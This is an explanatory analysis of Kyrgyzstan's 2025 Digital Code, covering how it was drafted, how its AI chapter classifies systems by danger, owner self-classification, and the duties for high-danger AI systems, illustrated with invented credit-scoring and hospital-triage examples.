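# Kyrgyzstan's 2025 Digital Code and its rules on artificial intelligence systems

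## What the Digital Code is and how it was drafted

The Digital Code of the Kyrgyz Republic is a 2025 statute that brings together Kyrgyzstan's law on personal data, digital services, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. In Kyrgyz law, a code is an act that covers a whole field systematically, as the criminal procedure code does, with general rules first and particular subjects after them. The Jogorku Kenesh, Kyrgyzstan's parliament, passed the Digital Code on 18 June 2025, and President Sadyr Japarov signed it that summer. AI systems have a chapter near the end, which was chapter 23 in the draft that went to parliament. It classifies systems by the danger they pose and takes its terms and many of its mechanisms from earlier chapters.

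The account of the Code's rules below relies on two documents that explain the Code at length, and notes where they differ. The first is the explanatory note to the draft, the Jogorku Kenesh's *Справка-обоснование к проекту Цифрового кодекса Кыргызской Республики*, signed by the digital minister, N. A. Kutnaeva. The second is a later set of training slides by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), *Цифровой кодекс*, taken from its website. The enacted text prevails over both.

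### Why a code

Kutnaeva's ministry counted more than a hundred legal acts of different rank that touched on telecommunications, digital government, personal data, cybersecurity and related subjects. The ministry wrote in the explanatory note that parliament had passed the laws among them without regard to one another, and that many of them conflicted.

The ministry then went through 21 groups of defects. State bodies demanded paper because no rule allowed purely digital dealings. Courts did not accept digital evidence. The personal data law, by then fifteen years old, recognised consent only in writing or under an electronic signature, and gave people no way to withdraw it. In item 13, the most relevant to AI, the ministry noted that Kyrgyzstan had no legislation on the use of big data or artificial intelligence. Item 21, which also bears on AI, was the lack of a law on regulatory sandboxes,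 which lift some rules temporarily so that a firm can try something new. The ministry thought the lack of such a law amounted to a ban on these experiments.

The ministry rejected amending the existing acts one by one as too slow, since officials would have had to revise laws, regulations and instructions while drafting new ones, and technology would have changed before they finished. With a single act, parliament could change the rules in several fields at once and keep later amendments consistent. Citizens, businesses and officials would also have one text to consult. ICNL names five laws that the Code consolidates, on communications (1998), personal information (2008), biometric registration (2014), electronic governance (2017) and electronic signatures (2017), together with about 100 subordinate acts.

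The ministry went further and called codification the only possible way to develop regulation in this field, which overstates the case. Slow lawmaking is a problem for codes as well as other statutes, and it is hard to see why an act of more than twenty chapters should be easier to keep current than a short law on AI. Inconsistency is a better argument for a code, because a hundred acts with a hundred sets of definitions need a common vocabulary, and amending them separately is a poor way to create one. The drafters were aware of the problem of slow lawmaking and wrote that the Code had to be flexible enough not to go out of date before its adoption. Several of the general rules described below are meant to provide that flexibility.

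### From the decree of 2020 to the vote of 2025

The drafting goes back to a presidential decree of 18 December 2020 on urgent measures to bring digital technology into state administration. The decree provided for submitting to parliament a draft Digital Code that would set uniform rules in a single document.

More than two and a half years later, on 3 August 2023, the government posted a draft on the national portal for public discussion of draft legislation, and nine users commented. According to the explanatory note, the ministry accepted some comments and wrote to the other commenters to explain why it had rejected theirs. The note does not name the commenters or describe their comments, so it does not show whether any of them mentioned AI. The ministry offered parliament summary tables "if necessary". Kutnaeva's is the only name on the note, which does not credit outside lawyers or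 civil-society groups with helping to draft the code.

Nine comments is very few for an act of this size, and the ministry's own assessment of the act's consequences also lacks detail. In a single sentence, the ministry ruled out negative effects in every category on the official checklist, including human rights, gender, the environment and corruption. It referred parliament to a separate regulatory impact analysis for economic effects and expected no extra cost to the state budget.

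*Legal Issues of Formation and Development of Digital Law*, by the Bishkek scholars Semenov and Semenov (2025), also starts from the gaps in Kyrgyz digital law. They submitted the article on 18 August 2023, two weeks after the consultation opened. ICNL points to foreign models including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its rules on digital services, Estonia's digital state, and Singapore, partly for its sandboxes.

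Between the consultation and the vote, President Japarov approved a wider policy concept, *Digital Transformation of the Kyrgyz Republic for 2024-2028*, by decree No. 90 of 5 April 2024. Its opening paragraphs describe AI as a technology that raises productivity several times over and permanently changes professions. Parliament passed the Code fourteen months later.

### Signature, number and entry into force

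Sources disagree about the date Japarov signed the Code. *Personal Data*, a government guide for investors by the National Investment Agency and Baker Tilly (2026), cites it as No. 178 of 31 July 2025. The digital ministry used the same date in its review of the year, according to Komarova's *In Kyrgyzstan, the Digital Code was adopted*. The US government's *Kyrgyzstan Country Commercial Guide* gives the date as 4 August.

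Japarov probably signed the Code on Thursday 31 July, and his administration announced it on Monday 4 August. *Kyrgyzstan sets legal foundation for digital age with new code adoption* (Janob, 2025) and Akchabar's *The President signed the Digital Code* (2025) both reported the news that morning, citing the president's administration. 24.kg's *President of Kyrgyzstan Sadyr Japarov signs Digital Code* relied on the president's press service. None of the three dates the signature to 4 August.

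*Decree atlas*, an unofficial list of Kyrgyz digital legislation, records the Digital Code as No. 178 and a separate law on enacting it as No. 179, both dated 31 July 2025.

The date the Code took effect is harder to determine. Akchabar reported in August 2025 that it would take effect in six months, and in December the state news agency Kabar's *Digital Code of Kyrgyzstan comes into force in 2026* (2025) still gave only the year. Six months from signature is 31 January 2026, but the date would be somewhat later if the period runs from official publication. The enactment law, No. 179, should give the answer. By June 2026 the investment agency was treating the Code as the governing law on personal data. Kazakhstan also has an act of the same name, dated 9 January 2026 (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026).

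### The conforming law of July 2026

A new code leaves older statutes with outdated terms and cross-references, which parliament usually corrects later in a conforming law. The ministry had planned for the period in between with bills that accompanied the draft, under which older acts would continue to apply wherever they did not contradict the Code.

Parliament passed the conforming law on 4 June 2026. Japarov's signing of it became public on 6 July, when K-News reported it in *Президент Кыргызстана подписал закон, регулирующий порядок доступа к базам сотовых компаний* (2026). The law aligns the terms of three acts with the Digital Code: the Criminal Procedure Code, the law on operational-search activity (roughly, covert investigation) and the law on counterintelligence.

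It deals mostly with surveillance. Telecommunications operators take on duties when the security services or police conduct covert operations over their networks, and they must pay for the necessary systems and devices themselves. The national security body becomes the owner of that equipment and keeps a central register of devices for covertly obtaining information. The Cabinet of Ministers will set the procedure for identifying or entering every mobile device in the country by its international code. A special procedure covers cutting off and restoring service to a particular device during a state of emergency, mass unrest or armed conflict. A final amendment removes the licence requirement for identifying device codes. K-News places this amendment in the counterintelligence law, but its content belongs in the law on licensing.

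Nothing in K-News's list concerns AI systems. The law still illustrates how the Code's categories work, because the "owner" of the surveillance equipment is the body that controls it, while someone else pays.

### The general rules behind the AI chapter

The draft has two parts. The General Part (chapters 1 to 9) sets out the principles, the state's regulatory powers, the objects and persons that digital law recognises, and common rules on rights and liability. The Special Part (from chapter 10) covers data, then services, then technological systems, and its last substantive chapter is on AI. The enacted Code may keep the draft's chapter numbers, since ICNL places trusted services such as digital signatures in chapter 17, as the draft did.

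Both documents also describe four levels of regulation, but they are not the same four.

| Level | Explanatory note to the draft | Training slides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital data, records and resources | Data and records |
| 2 | Digital services | Digital resources, such as databases and registers |
| 3 | Digital technological systems | Digital services |
| 4 | Infrastructure on which those systems stand | Digital ecosystems |

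The ministry lists AI systems at the third level, alongside telecommunications networks and data centres. ICNL's list has no separate level for them, although another ICNL slide describes technological systems as supporting everything else. The ministry's version fits the order of the Special Part better. Only the enacted text can settle which version is right, but the answer probably matters little to an AI company, because its duties come from the AI chapter.

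A more important term is **digital technological system**, the Code's category for technical systems that process data. According to the explanatory note, chapter 20 of the draft lets anyone create and use such systems, whatever their nationality, form of ownership or choice of technology. The state regulates particular kinds only to prevent harm to people, property, the environment or security, or to make sure systems can work with one another. The draft has four regulated kinds: telecommunications networks, radio equipment, state and municipal systems, and AI systems. Data centres are also technological systems, but they are not on that list. Anyone may therefore create and use AI systems by default, but the drafters had already decided that there was reason to regulate them.

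The **owner** has most of the duties. The Russian word, *владелец*, in legal usage means the person who holds and controls a thing, whether or not they have title to it. The ministry based the Code on a right that it compared to property. Under this right, the owner of a digital object decides who may access it, and "access rights" limit that control in the interest of the community. ICNL similarly defines the owner of a digital resource as the person who may manage access to it and who sets the terms of use. By that logic, a bank that runs a credit-scoring model on its own terms would be the model's owner, even if another firm had built it.

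The **data principal** is the person to whom data relate. ICNL's definition is broader than the ministry's because it covers companies as well as individuals, and also anyone who creates a digital record. The term matters for AI because, according to ICNL, a rule outside the AI chapter lets a data principal demand that automated decisions stop and that a human take part in reviewing them.

According to ICNL, Article 4 gives the Code precedence over other normative acts that conflict with it. The Code's provisions bind directly, even where no subordinate act has been issued, and executive bodies may issue such acts only within limits the Code expressly sets. ICNL presents this as a way to end chaotic rule-making by individual departments. Subordinate acts are still necessary, however, and the Cabinet has since adopted detailed requirements for AI systems on the basis of the Code, as 24.kg's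 *Cabinet approves requirements for safety and quality of AI systems* reported.

The ministry took the unusual approach of defining the draft Code's scope mainly by persons rather than territory. It argued that a law confined to national territory protects people poorly on platforms governed by another country's law, and that extraterritorial claims only create more conflicts between legal systems. It expected online communities to build the Code's provisions into their own rules voluntarily, with compulsion as an exception for cases where someone had broken both the Code and the community's rules. This approach may suit a forum or a marketplace, but it is a poor fit for owners of dangerous AI systems, who face mandatory requirements whether or not any community has adopted them.

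The Code names no regulators. According to ICNL, it sets out a regulator's powers and the requirements the regulator must meet, and the Cabinet then designates a body, so that parliament need not amend the Code after every government reshuffle. The draft provides for a coordinating body and sectoral regulators with expert councils. According to the investment agency's guide, the authorised body for personal data is the State Agency for Personal Data Protection. For AI, ICNL says only that existing structures will handle regulation, with no new agency.

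This design may already have had its first test. *Decree atlas* lists a presidential decree of 30 April 2026 that abolished the digital ministry, which sponsored the Code, and moved its functions to the Presidential Administration. The list is unofficial and gives no decree number, so the entry needs confirmation. If the entry is right, the government could reassign the ministry's role under the Code without going back to parliament.

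The last of these general rules is **special regulation**, the Code's name for a regulatory sandbox. In the draft, it is a temporary exemption from duties under the Code for testing a digital innovation. The exemption can last three years, the ministry's estimate of the industry's average investment cycle, with a further six months to decide whether to extend it or change the law permanently. The results must be published as open data. ICNL adds that the president approves each regime, and lists AI among the technologies for which the mechanism is especially important.

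The two documents differ on which duties an exemption can cover. The explanatory note limits exemptions to duties that the Code itself imposes, because the ministry did not want experiments to intrude on other fields of law without proper debate. ICNL refers more loosely to duties under "existing legislation". On the ministry's narrower reading, special regulation could exempt a company testing a diagnostic AI system in a hospital from requirements of the AI chapter, but not from health law.

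## Which AI systems the Code covers and how it classifies their danger

Special regulation is useful only to companies that the AI chapter burdens, and the burdens are meant to be light for most AI systems. The heavier rules apply to high-danger systems, and a system's owner decides whether it is high-danger.

The classes below are described from the explanatory note, ICNL's slides and press reports, not from the enacted AI chapter. Neither the note nor the slides define an AI system or give the chapter's article numbers. The definition therefore remains unclear, although some of its likely limits can be inferred.

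### What counts as an AI system

Chapter 1 of the draft defines the Code's terms, so the definition of an AI system may be there rather than in the AI chapter. The definition has to include some criterion that distinguishes AI systems within the broader category of digital technological systems, which includes even payroll programs.

Whether simple software counts as AI depends on how a law defines it, as two foreign definitions show. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AI as an ability to imitate human cognitive functions, with results that match or exceed those of human intellectual work. A program that calculates customs duty from a fixed table infers nothing,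 so it falls outside the EU definition. It could fall within Kazakhstan's, because it does a clerk's mental work faster and with fewer mistakes.

ICNL describes the European approach as the basis of the Kyrgyz rules, which makes the narrower reading more likely, though this is only an inference. But some of the Code's other categories are very broad. For example, ICNL says that a paper card index is an information system.

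Some of the protection against bad software comes from outside the AI chapter and doesn't depend on whether a program counts as AI. According to ICNL, the Code's rule on automated decisions applies where the results of data processing create, change or end a legal relationship with no human involved. A program that stops someone's pension under three fixed rules would meet that test even if it weren't classed as AI.

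A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can draft emails in one office and sort patients in another. Both documents are about AI systems, and the test for high danger, as ICNL presents it, concerns how AI is used. A chatbot built on a language model is therefore very probably covered, and its class should depend on what it is for. Neither document has a separate category for the model itself, so it is unclear whether a foreign developer that only supplies a model has any obligations under the chapter.

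### Freedom by default

According to ICNL, AI systems can by default be created and used "without restriction", and the state imposes no prior barriers. The exceptions are categories of system whose use may create heightened risks to citizens' rights and legitimate interests, or to the security of society or the state.

Developers choose their own methods, but according to ICNL, they must follow the chapter's design principles and take account of widely used standards and accepted international practice. A system that meets the Code's specific requirements is presumed to satisfy the principles. Most of those requirements apply to high-danger systems, so the owner of an ordinary one should have little trouble complying.

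The Cabinet resolution further limits this freedom. It requires all owners of AI systems, public or private, to assess their systems' safety at every stage of the life cycle, 24.kg reported. By default, then, owners need no prior permission, but even a florist with a chatbot must carry out an assessment to establish that nothing more is required.

ICNL lists three kinds of system that the default does not fully cover:

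- **Prohibited systems** create an unacceptable risk of violating human rights and fundamental freedoms.
- **High-danger systems** need special controls and additional safety guarantees.
- **Systems "of limited transparency"** must disclose that they use AI when they interact with people.

These three categories can overlap and are not levels on a single scale. For example, a chatbot that gives medical advice could be high-danger and also have to disclose that it is AI.

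### Whether the Code bans any AI system

The ministry's explanatory note refers to "restrictions" on designing, developing and using AI, but describes only high-danger systems and disclosure duties. It does not mention prohibited systems.

ICNL prepared its slides later, so parliament may have added a ban in the meantime, but the evidence for this is weak. ICNL gives prohibited systems a single line, with no example or article number, while high-danger systems get their own slide. The line also resembles the usual description of the EU AI Act, whose top class is "unacceptable risk", and could easily have come from there. A ban is possible, but it can't be confirmed as Kyrgyz law without an article to cite.

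If the enacted ban is as general as ICNL's description of it, it will be hard to apply. The EU AI Act lists the practices it prohibits, including certain kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ban that refers only to unacceptable risk leaves someone to decide which risks are unacceptable. If the system's owner decides, the ban will apply only when owners judge their own systems to be unacceptable.

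An AI system could still be unlawful under rules outside the AI chapter. According to the explanatory note, Chapter 10 of the draft prohibits unfair processing of digital data and lists what counts as unfair. An owner could not lawfully run a system that depended on any of the listed kinds of processing, whatever its danger class.

### How a system becomes high-danger

According to ICNL, the owner determines whether the use of AI increases the risk to people's life and health, constitutional rights and freedoms, public safety and order, economic stability, or the environment.

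The owner of an AI system determines its danger class by applying an assessment method. The explanatory note called for criteria to identify high-danger systems, and the digital ministry later listed risk assessment criteria among the Code's contents, as Komarova reported. The Cabinet resolution then set requirements for the assessment method, according to 24.kg. ICNL adds that professional associations of AI owners, which the Code encourages, must have their own method for assessing danger. None of these accounts includes a scoring scale or a cut-off.

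If the question is whether AI *increases* a risk, the owner needs a baseline to compare it with. Suppose a hospital replaces a nurse's judgement with a tool that makes half as many mistakes. The risk to life has gone down, so on a literal reading the tool is not high-danger, even though its remaining mistakes can kill. The better reading is to classify a system by how much harm it could do if it failed. Otherwise a tool would escape the accuracy and reliability requirements because it is accurate and reliable.

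The amount of risk also matters, since even a navigation app adds a tiny risk to life every time it distracts a driver. ICNL reports that the Code bases risk management in general on the likelihood of harm and its possible scale. Those factors are sensible, but they don't give owners a threshold between ordinary and high danger.

ICNL's list of five interests also omits property, although property is one of the grounds for regulating technological systems in the explanatory note. "Economic stability" is on the list, but it seems to mean the stability of the whole economy, which an investment program that loses one family's savings does not threaten. The program might qualify through constitutional rights, since the constitution protects property, but then almost any financial software would qualify too.

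### Three invented examples

An online clothes shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about sizes, delivery and returns. The shop pays a foreign company for access to the chatbot's underlying language model.

The shop is the chatbot's owner because it decides what the bot does and who may use it. The bot is almost certainly an AI system, since a language model infers its answers. A wrong answer about a return loses the customer a little time or money, which does not seriously affect any of the five interests, so the bot is an ordinary system. Because the bot talks to people, the shop must tell them that it is AI. If the shop started selling medicines and let the bot advise on doses, its mistakes could endanger life and health, and its class would probably change.

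A bank trains a credit-scoring model on past loans and automatically refuses applicants who score below a set threshold.

The bank is the owner, and a trained model is an AI system on any likely definition. The model doesn't threaten life, health, public order or the environment. It probably doesn't threaten economic stability either, unless most of the country's lenders come to rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once. The remaining concern is constitutional rights. A model trained on past decisions can reproduce past discrimination, for example against women or an ethnic minority, which is a good reason to classify it as high-danger. The bank could reply that loan officers also discriminate and that the model may do so less. The classification then depends on whether the model's danger is measured against that of loan officers, which is unresolved. High-danger is the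 safer classification, but a bank could defend the other one.

The rule on automated decisions may not fill the gap. A loan approval creates a legal relationship, but a refusal arguably does not change the applicant's legal position. If the enacted wording matches ICNL's summary, rejected applicants could have trouble invoking the rule, although they are the ones who need it.

A public hospital buys a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A nurse sees the ranking and can change it.

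Here it is less obvious who the owner is. If the hospital runs the tool and sets the terms of access, the hospital is the owner. If the vendor runs it remotely and can change or withdraw it at will, the vendor may be the owner instead, and each could leave the assessment to the other. The danger is easier to judge. The tool should be classified as high-danger because it puts life and health directly at risk, since a patient ranked too low may die in the waiting room. The nurse's power to overrule the tool reduces the risk, but staff in a crowded department will often follow the ranking, and neither document mentions an exemption for tools that only advise. The tool may also be a state or municipal technological system, which the draft regulates separately, so the hospital could have to follow two sets of rules.

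### The dispute over self-classification

According to ICNL, letting owners assess the danger of their own AI systems is part of a deliberately light approach that does not require certification for most AI systems and protects start-ups from excessive regulation.

Owners know best what their systems are for and who uses them, but they often know much less about how the systems work, because many buy or rent their models. The clothes shop, for example, knows nothing about how its chatbot's model was trained. The bigger problem is that owners who know a system is dangerous may not report it. A high-danger rating requires the owner to run a risk management system and publish technical documentation, among other things, and a low rating avoids nearly all of this. Owners therefore benefit from rating danger low, and will tend to classify doubtful cases, such as the credit model, as ordinary.

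Penalties could discourage false classification, but the known ones are small. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduces fines for digital violations* puts the maximum fine under the law that accompanied the Code at 65,000 soms, or roughly $740. Even if that maximum applied to a false classification, a bank would probably pay less than it had saved by avoiding the paperwork.

Public disclosure is also a weak check on ratings. ICNL reports that owners must publish risk management data and test results for high-danger AI. An owner who rates a system as ordinary also avoids this duty, so outsiders don't get the information they would need to dispute the rating. Associations of owners could help by reviewing their members' assessments, but those members have the same interest in low ratings.

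Defenders of self-classification argue that the state lacks the experts to classify systems itself. The ministry's explanatory note lends this some support, since it attributed the courts' refusal to recognise digital evidence to a lack of competence and a poor understanding of digital law. But a regulator that cannot classify a credit model will also struggle to check the bank's classification of it, and self-classification then only postpones the problem until someone is hurt. The defenders' best answer is that checking a few suspicious cases takes far fewer experts than approving every system. That is right, provided that the regulator can demand the owner's written assessment and overrule it. Neither document describes such a power for AI, although the Code's general rules on supervision may supply one.

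Prior approval slows small firms, and a start-up can run out of money while it waits for a permit. Parliament or the Cabinet could instead publish a list of high-danger uses, which a small firm could read in an afternoon. For that firm, a list might well be less of a burden than the present system, under which every owner has to assess every AI system and can't be sure of the result.

The premises support a good argument against licensing AI systems but only a weak one against a list, which would remove most of the owner's freedom to rate a system's danger as low. Kazakhstan also leaves classification to the owner or proprietor, who chooses between minimum, medium and high risk (EY, 2025).

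### The classes compared with the EU AI Act

ICNL says the drafters adapted the European approach and left out procedures and institutions that were too complex. The Code's classes look similar to those in the EU AI Act. The table uses the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, including a later start for the high-risk duties, so the Act's current dates and details need checking against its amended text.

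| | Kyrgyz Digital Code, according to the note and slides | EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Systems with an unacceptable risk to human rights; only in the slides | A list of prohibited practices |
| High danger or high risk | Use increases the risk to one of five interests | Certain regulated products and their safety components, and a list of uses |
| Disclosure | Systems that interact with people | Systems that interact with people, and some AI-generated content |
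| General-purpose models | No separate class | Separate duties, heavier for the most powerful models |
| Who assigns the class | The owner | Lawmakers write the lists; the provider applies them |

The lists make the most difference. The EU AI Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients as high-risk uses, so the bank and the hospital could classify their systems without debating baselines. A provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or markets it under its own name, can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment. It cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people, as credit scoring does.

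Like Kyrgyzstan, the EU relies heavily on companies, and for most of the listed uses the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. But the Kyrgyz approach lacks the EU's fixed list, against which others can check a company's assessment.

The Code also assigns classification to a different party than EU law does. In the EU, the developer of a credit model would normally classify it once for all its customers. In Kyrgyzstan, each bank that runs the model on its own terms is an owner and makes its own assessment, so two banks in Bishkek could use the same model for the same loans and put it in different classes.

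## What owners, developers and users of AI systems must do

A bank that classes its credit-scoring model as high-danger must manage the model's risks, check its data, document it, publish its test results and confirm that it meets the rules. The Code's rules on automated decisions and security incidents apply to the model whatever its class.

As with the classes, the sources for these duties are the explanatory note, ICNL's slides and press reports, not the enacted AI chapter.

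### Developers, owners and users

Chapter 6 of the draft lists the persons that digital law recognises. The explanatory note gives eight, including the owner of a technological system, the user, the data principal and the processor, who handles data on someone else's behalf. Developers are not on the list. They have some duties under the AI chapter because it covers design and development, but a firm that writes a model and sells it outright has no general status of its own.

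ICNL points out that one person can hold several roles at once. A bank that trains its own model is both developer and owner. If the bank instead rents a model that a vendor hosts, the vendor is the developer and probably also the processor of the bank's data. If a car dealer uses the bank's model to offer loans in its showroom, the dealer is a user and the car buyer is the data principal.

It is unclear who is liable if the model harms the buyer. According to the explanatory note, the AI chapter sets liability for designing, developing and using AI systems, so each firm may be liable for its own part, but the ministry did not explain how to divide liability between them. According to ICNL, owners are responsible for compliance, and the Code gives people a basis for claims against providers and owners, including for damages. The buyer would therefore probably claim against the bank, which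 could then try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. That may not help a small bank whose foreign vendor has excluded nearly all liability.

The phrase "increased danger" could expose the owner to more liability. In the civil law of Kyrgyzstan and other former Soviet states, the holder of a "source of increased danger", such as a car, generally pays for the harm it causes even when not at fault. A court might treat a high-danger AI system the same way. Neither the ministry nor ICNL draws this connection, but a bank's lawyers should consider it before choosing a class.

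### The seven design principles

Everyone who designs an AI system must follow seven principles. ICNL briefly explains each one and describes what most of them require of high-danger systems.

| Principle | General meaning | For high-danger systems |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Keep possible harm from the system to a minimum | A risk management system |
| Openness | Make information about the system and its workings available | Documentation of its architecture and how it operates |
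| Explainability | Be able to explain its decisions | Be able to explain the logic behind them |
| Controllability | Be able to manage and check its operation | Means for people to oversee it and intervene |
| Accuracy | Few errors and good results | Strict testing and validation |
| Reliability | Stable and predictable operation | Strict testing and validation |
| Digital resilience | Security against threats | Protection from cyberattacks and unauthorised access |

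The last row covers less than the Code's general idea of digital resilience, which also includes recovering quickly after an incident. The general rules are based on the premise that nobody can protect a system against every threat.

The principles can conflict. For example, a complex credit model may predict defaults better than a simple one but be much harder to explain. ICNL does not say whether accuracy or explainability takes priority.

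The Code reduces this problem by presuming that a system complies with the principles if it meets the Code's specific requirements. This helps a start-up, which can work through a list of requirements but would struggle to prove that its product is "open". Legal presumptions can usually be rebutted with contrary evidence. If this one can, a customer could show that a bank's model makes far more mistakes about applicants from one region, and argue that it breaches the accuracy principle even though the bank has met every requirement. If it can't, the principles add almost nothing wherever specific requirements exist. ICNL says the presumption gives developers legal certainty, which fits the second reading better, but the answer depends on the enacted wording.

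### What the Cabinet resolution adds

The Cabinet resolution turns several of these principles into detailed requirements. This description relies on 24.kg's December 2025 summary rather than the resolution's text, and the summary does not give the resolution's number or any numerical thresholds.

One part of the resolution sets requirements for the method of assessing an AI system's safety. The other parts, which concern high-danger systems, contain rules on risk management and data quality, requirements for technical documentation, and criteria for the remaining principles, including transparency and digital resilience.

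Every owner must carry out the resolution's measures and assess the system's safety at all stages of its life cycle. This is probably the same assessment that decides the danger class, because in 24.kg's summary the heavier duties apply once a system "is identified as high-risk". If so, the class can change after launch, and a bank that retrains its model, or starts using it to set credit limits as well as to approve loans, would need to recheck the class. The summary does not cover how often owners must repeat the assessment or what counts as a new stage.

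The documentation requirements apply to developers as well as owners. A bank that has bought a model, for example, needs the developer's help to describe the model's architecture. Enforcing the requirements against a developer abroad would be difficult, so a sensible bank would make the documents a condition of purchase.

The resolution takes effect 15 days after the Code. If the Code took effect six months after signature, as Akchabar's report implies, the resolution took effect in mid-February 2026. 24.kg mentions no grace period for systems already in use.

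### The duties for high-danger systems

According to ICNL, a risk management system under the Code starts with a list of risks, each with its likelihood and the possible scale of harm. The owner then sets out measures to reduce the likelihood or harm of each risk, and must review them periodically and change them in light of new data and incidents. Owners decide how much money and staff this needs, taking into account the state of technology, the amount and nature of the data, and the interests of the people affected.

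The explanatory note mentions data quality requirements for high-danger systems but does not describe them. For a credit model, checking only that each record is correct would not be enough. A bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model trained on accurate records could therefore still misjudge people like those the bank used to refuse. A useful requirement would cover both the accuracy of the data and whether they represent the people the model will score.

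24.kg reported that the owner of an AI system must develop and publish technical documentation for it. The explanatory note mentions requirements for the documentation but not its publication, so the duty to publish may have been added later.

**Publication of test results.** ICNL reports that owners must publish data about risk management and the results of testing high-danger AI as publicly accessible records. It also reports that the Code forbids any requirement that would threaten digital resilience. An owner could use that ban to withhold part of the results. This would be reasonable for a list of unrepaired security holes, which would help attackers. It would be a poor reason to hide how often a credit model is wrong about women, since that error rate wouldn't help anyone break into a bank's systems.

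According to the explanatory note, owners must also confirm that their high-danger systems meet the mandatory requirements. This seems hard to reconcile with one of ICNL's main claims about the Code.

### Is certification voluntary?

ICNL heads one of its points "voluntary certification", but explains more narrowly that the Code does not require certification for most systems. That explanation is consistent with a duty to confirm the conformity of high-danger systems, because most AI systems are not high-danger.

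The duties of an owner of a high-danger system depend on how the owner must confirm its conformity. Under technical regulation in Kyrgyzstan and the rest of the Eurasian Economic Union, suppliers can confirm the conformity of many products by signing a declaration, while other products need a certificate from an accredited body. If the AI chapter allows declarations, a bank can test its own credit model and sign for the result, but if it requires certificates, an accredited body must certify high-danger systems.

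AI systems seem more likely to need a declaration than a certificate. ICNL stresses self-assessment and the absence of costly procedures, and 24.kg lists full compliance among owners' duties but doesn't mention an outside certifier. ICNL does mention mandatory certification in its slide on internet-connected devices, so a smart camera might need a certificate as a device even if its AI doesn't.

A system of declarations would be cheap but would add little independent checking, because the bank would classify the model, test it and vouch for its own tests.

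### Professional associations

Some checking could come from other owners. The Code encourages owners of AI systems to form professional associations, which ICNL expects to monitor their members and help them with methods. Each association must adopt six documents:

1. a code of professional ethics
2. a method for assessing how dangerous an AI system is
3. a method for managing risks
4. methods for designing and developing systems
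5. a method for managing digital data
6. requirements for a quality management system.

Three of the documents, on danger, risks and data, deal with the same subjects as the Cabinet resolution. The resolution sets requirements for an assessment method, which suggests that the Cabinet expects others to write the method. A small lender could then use its association's method instead of writing its own, which is probably the best reason to join the association.

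The arrangement is much weaker as supervision. ICNL does not mention anyone who must approve the six documents, or what happens to a member that ignores them. Owners do not appear to have to join, and those who want to avoid scrutiny have the least reason to. ICNL adds that the state keeps control over compliance with the basic principles, so an association's approval should not protect a member from the regulator.

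### Disclosure, automated decisions and incidents

According to the explanatory note, users of certain AI systems and "other persons" have disclosure duties. In ICNL's version, the duty covers systems that interact with people. A scoring model behind an application form arguably doesn't interact with people, so a bank may have to label its chatbot but not the model it uses to refuse a loan. Applicants would then have to rely on their general right to information about how the bank processes their data.

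The rule on automated decisions lets data principals demand that a human take part in a review. According to ICNL, suppliers of technological systems should keep logs and record the grounds for decisions so that people can trace and contest them. Owners must be able to prove to inspectors that their processing is lawful. Contracts that execute themselves through program code must include a way to resolve disputes with a human involved.

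The weak point is the phrase "take part", because an employee who looks at the score and confirms it has taken part in the review without helping the customer. Effective review needs someone who can see the grounds for the decision and has the power to change it. The controllability requirement points towards a similar standard for high-danger systems, and owners of ordinary systems would do well to follow it too.

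ICNL says that the owner of digital records or the provider of a digital service must notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering an incident that harms digital resilience or data principals' rights. A processor has 48 hours to notify the record owner. If the owner learns of the incident only from the processor, and the 72 hours start then, the regulator might not be notified until five days after the processor discovered it.

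The notice must describe the incident, the systems involved, the likely number of people affected, the consequences and the response, and name a contact person. The sender must update the notice as new facts emerge and explain any delay in sending it.

ICNL's list of those who must notify does not include owners of AI systems. This should seldom matter, because nearly any organisation that runs an AI system also owns records or provides a service.

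### A credit-scoring model from design to complaint

Before training a model, the bank must first determine whether it may legally use its old loan files. The Code lists the only permitted grounds for processing personal data (see *Personal Data*). Scoring a new applicant is easy to justify as preparing a contract at the applicant's request. Training a model on former customers' data is harder to justify, because the bank doesn't need the model to perform contracts that have already ended. It would have to show a legitimate interest that does not violate those customers' rights, or get their consent.

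The bank could try to avoid the question by anonymising the customers' data. ICNL says that anonymised data need no consent, but it says on one slide that anonymisation ends data principals' rights and on another that they keep all of them. Until the enacted text settles the point, the bank should not assume that anonymisation frees it from its former customers' claims.

The bank must also build privacy into the design, keep records of its data operations, train its staff and, if it has more than ten employees, appoint someone responsible for personal data. It then assesses the model's danger. If it classifies the model as high-danger, it sets up risk management, tests the model, publishes the documentation and results, and confirms conformity.

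If the model then rejects a shopkeeper's application because her file wrongly shows an unpaid loan, her simplest remedy is under data law. She can ask to see her data, have the error corrected and apply again, without arguing about whether the refusal was legally an automated decision.

A refused loan applicant has a harder case if her data are correct but she thinks the bank's model is unfair. She can ask for human review, but the bank may reply that the rule on automated decisions doesn't cover refusals. Objecting to the processing would not get her the loan. She could go to court or complain to the data protection agency, though the agency may consider the model's accuracy outside its remit.

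ICNL describes a complaints procedure with fixed deadlines. The regulator has three working days to notify the provider and 14 to decide, and the provider then has five to fix the problem. The procedure covers only state digital services, so the shopkeeper would have a clearer way to complain if a state service had made the mistake.

The incident rules would apply to a larger failure. If a faulty update marked a thousand customers as defaulters, the bank should notify the regulator within 72 hours, because the error would harm their rights even though no hacker was involved.

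### Supervision, penalties and practice

None of these documents names a regulator for AI. Komarova reports that the digital ministry's review of 2025 listed a coordinating body among the Code's contents, but does not name the body. The State Agency for Personal Data Protection covers the data side of the bank's model and the National Bank supervises the bank, but neither role amounts to supervising compliance with the AI chapter.

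The digital ministry would have been the obvious candidate before its reported abolition in April 2026. The Presidential Administration reportedly took over the ministry's functions, but the unofficial *Decree atlas* lists the regulations for the Administration's new structure as still pending. It also lists a national AI strategy as pending, still unsigned as of May 2026.

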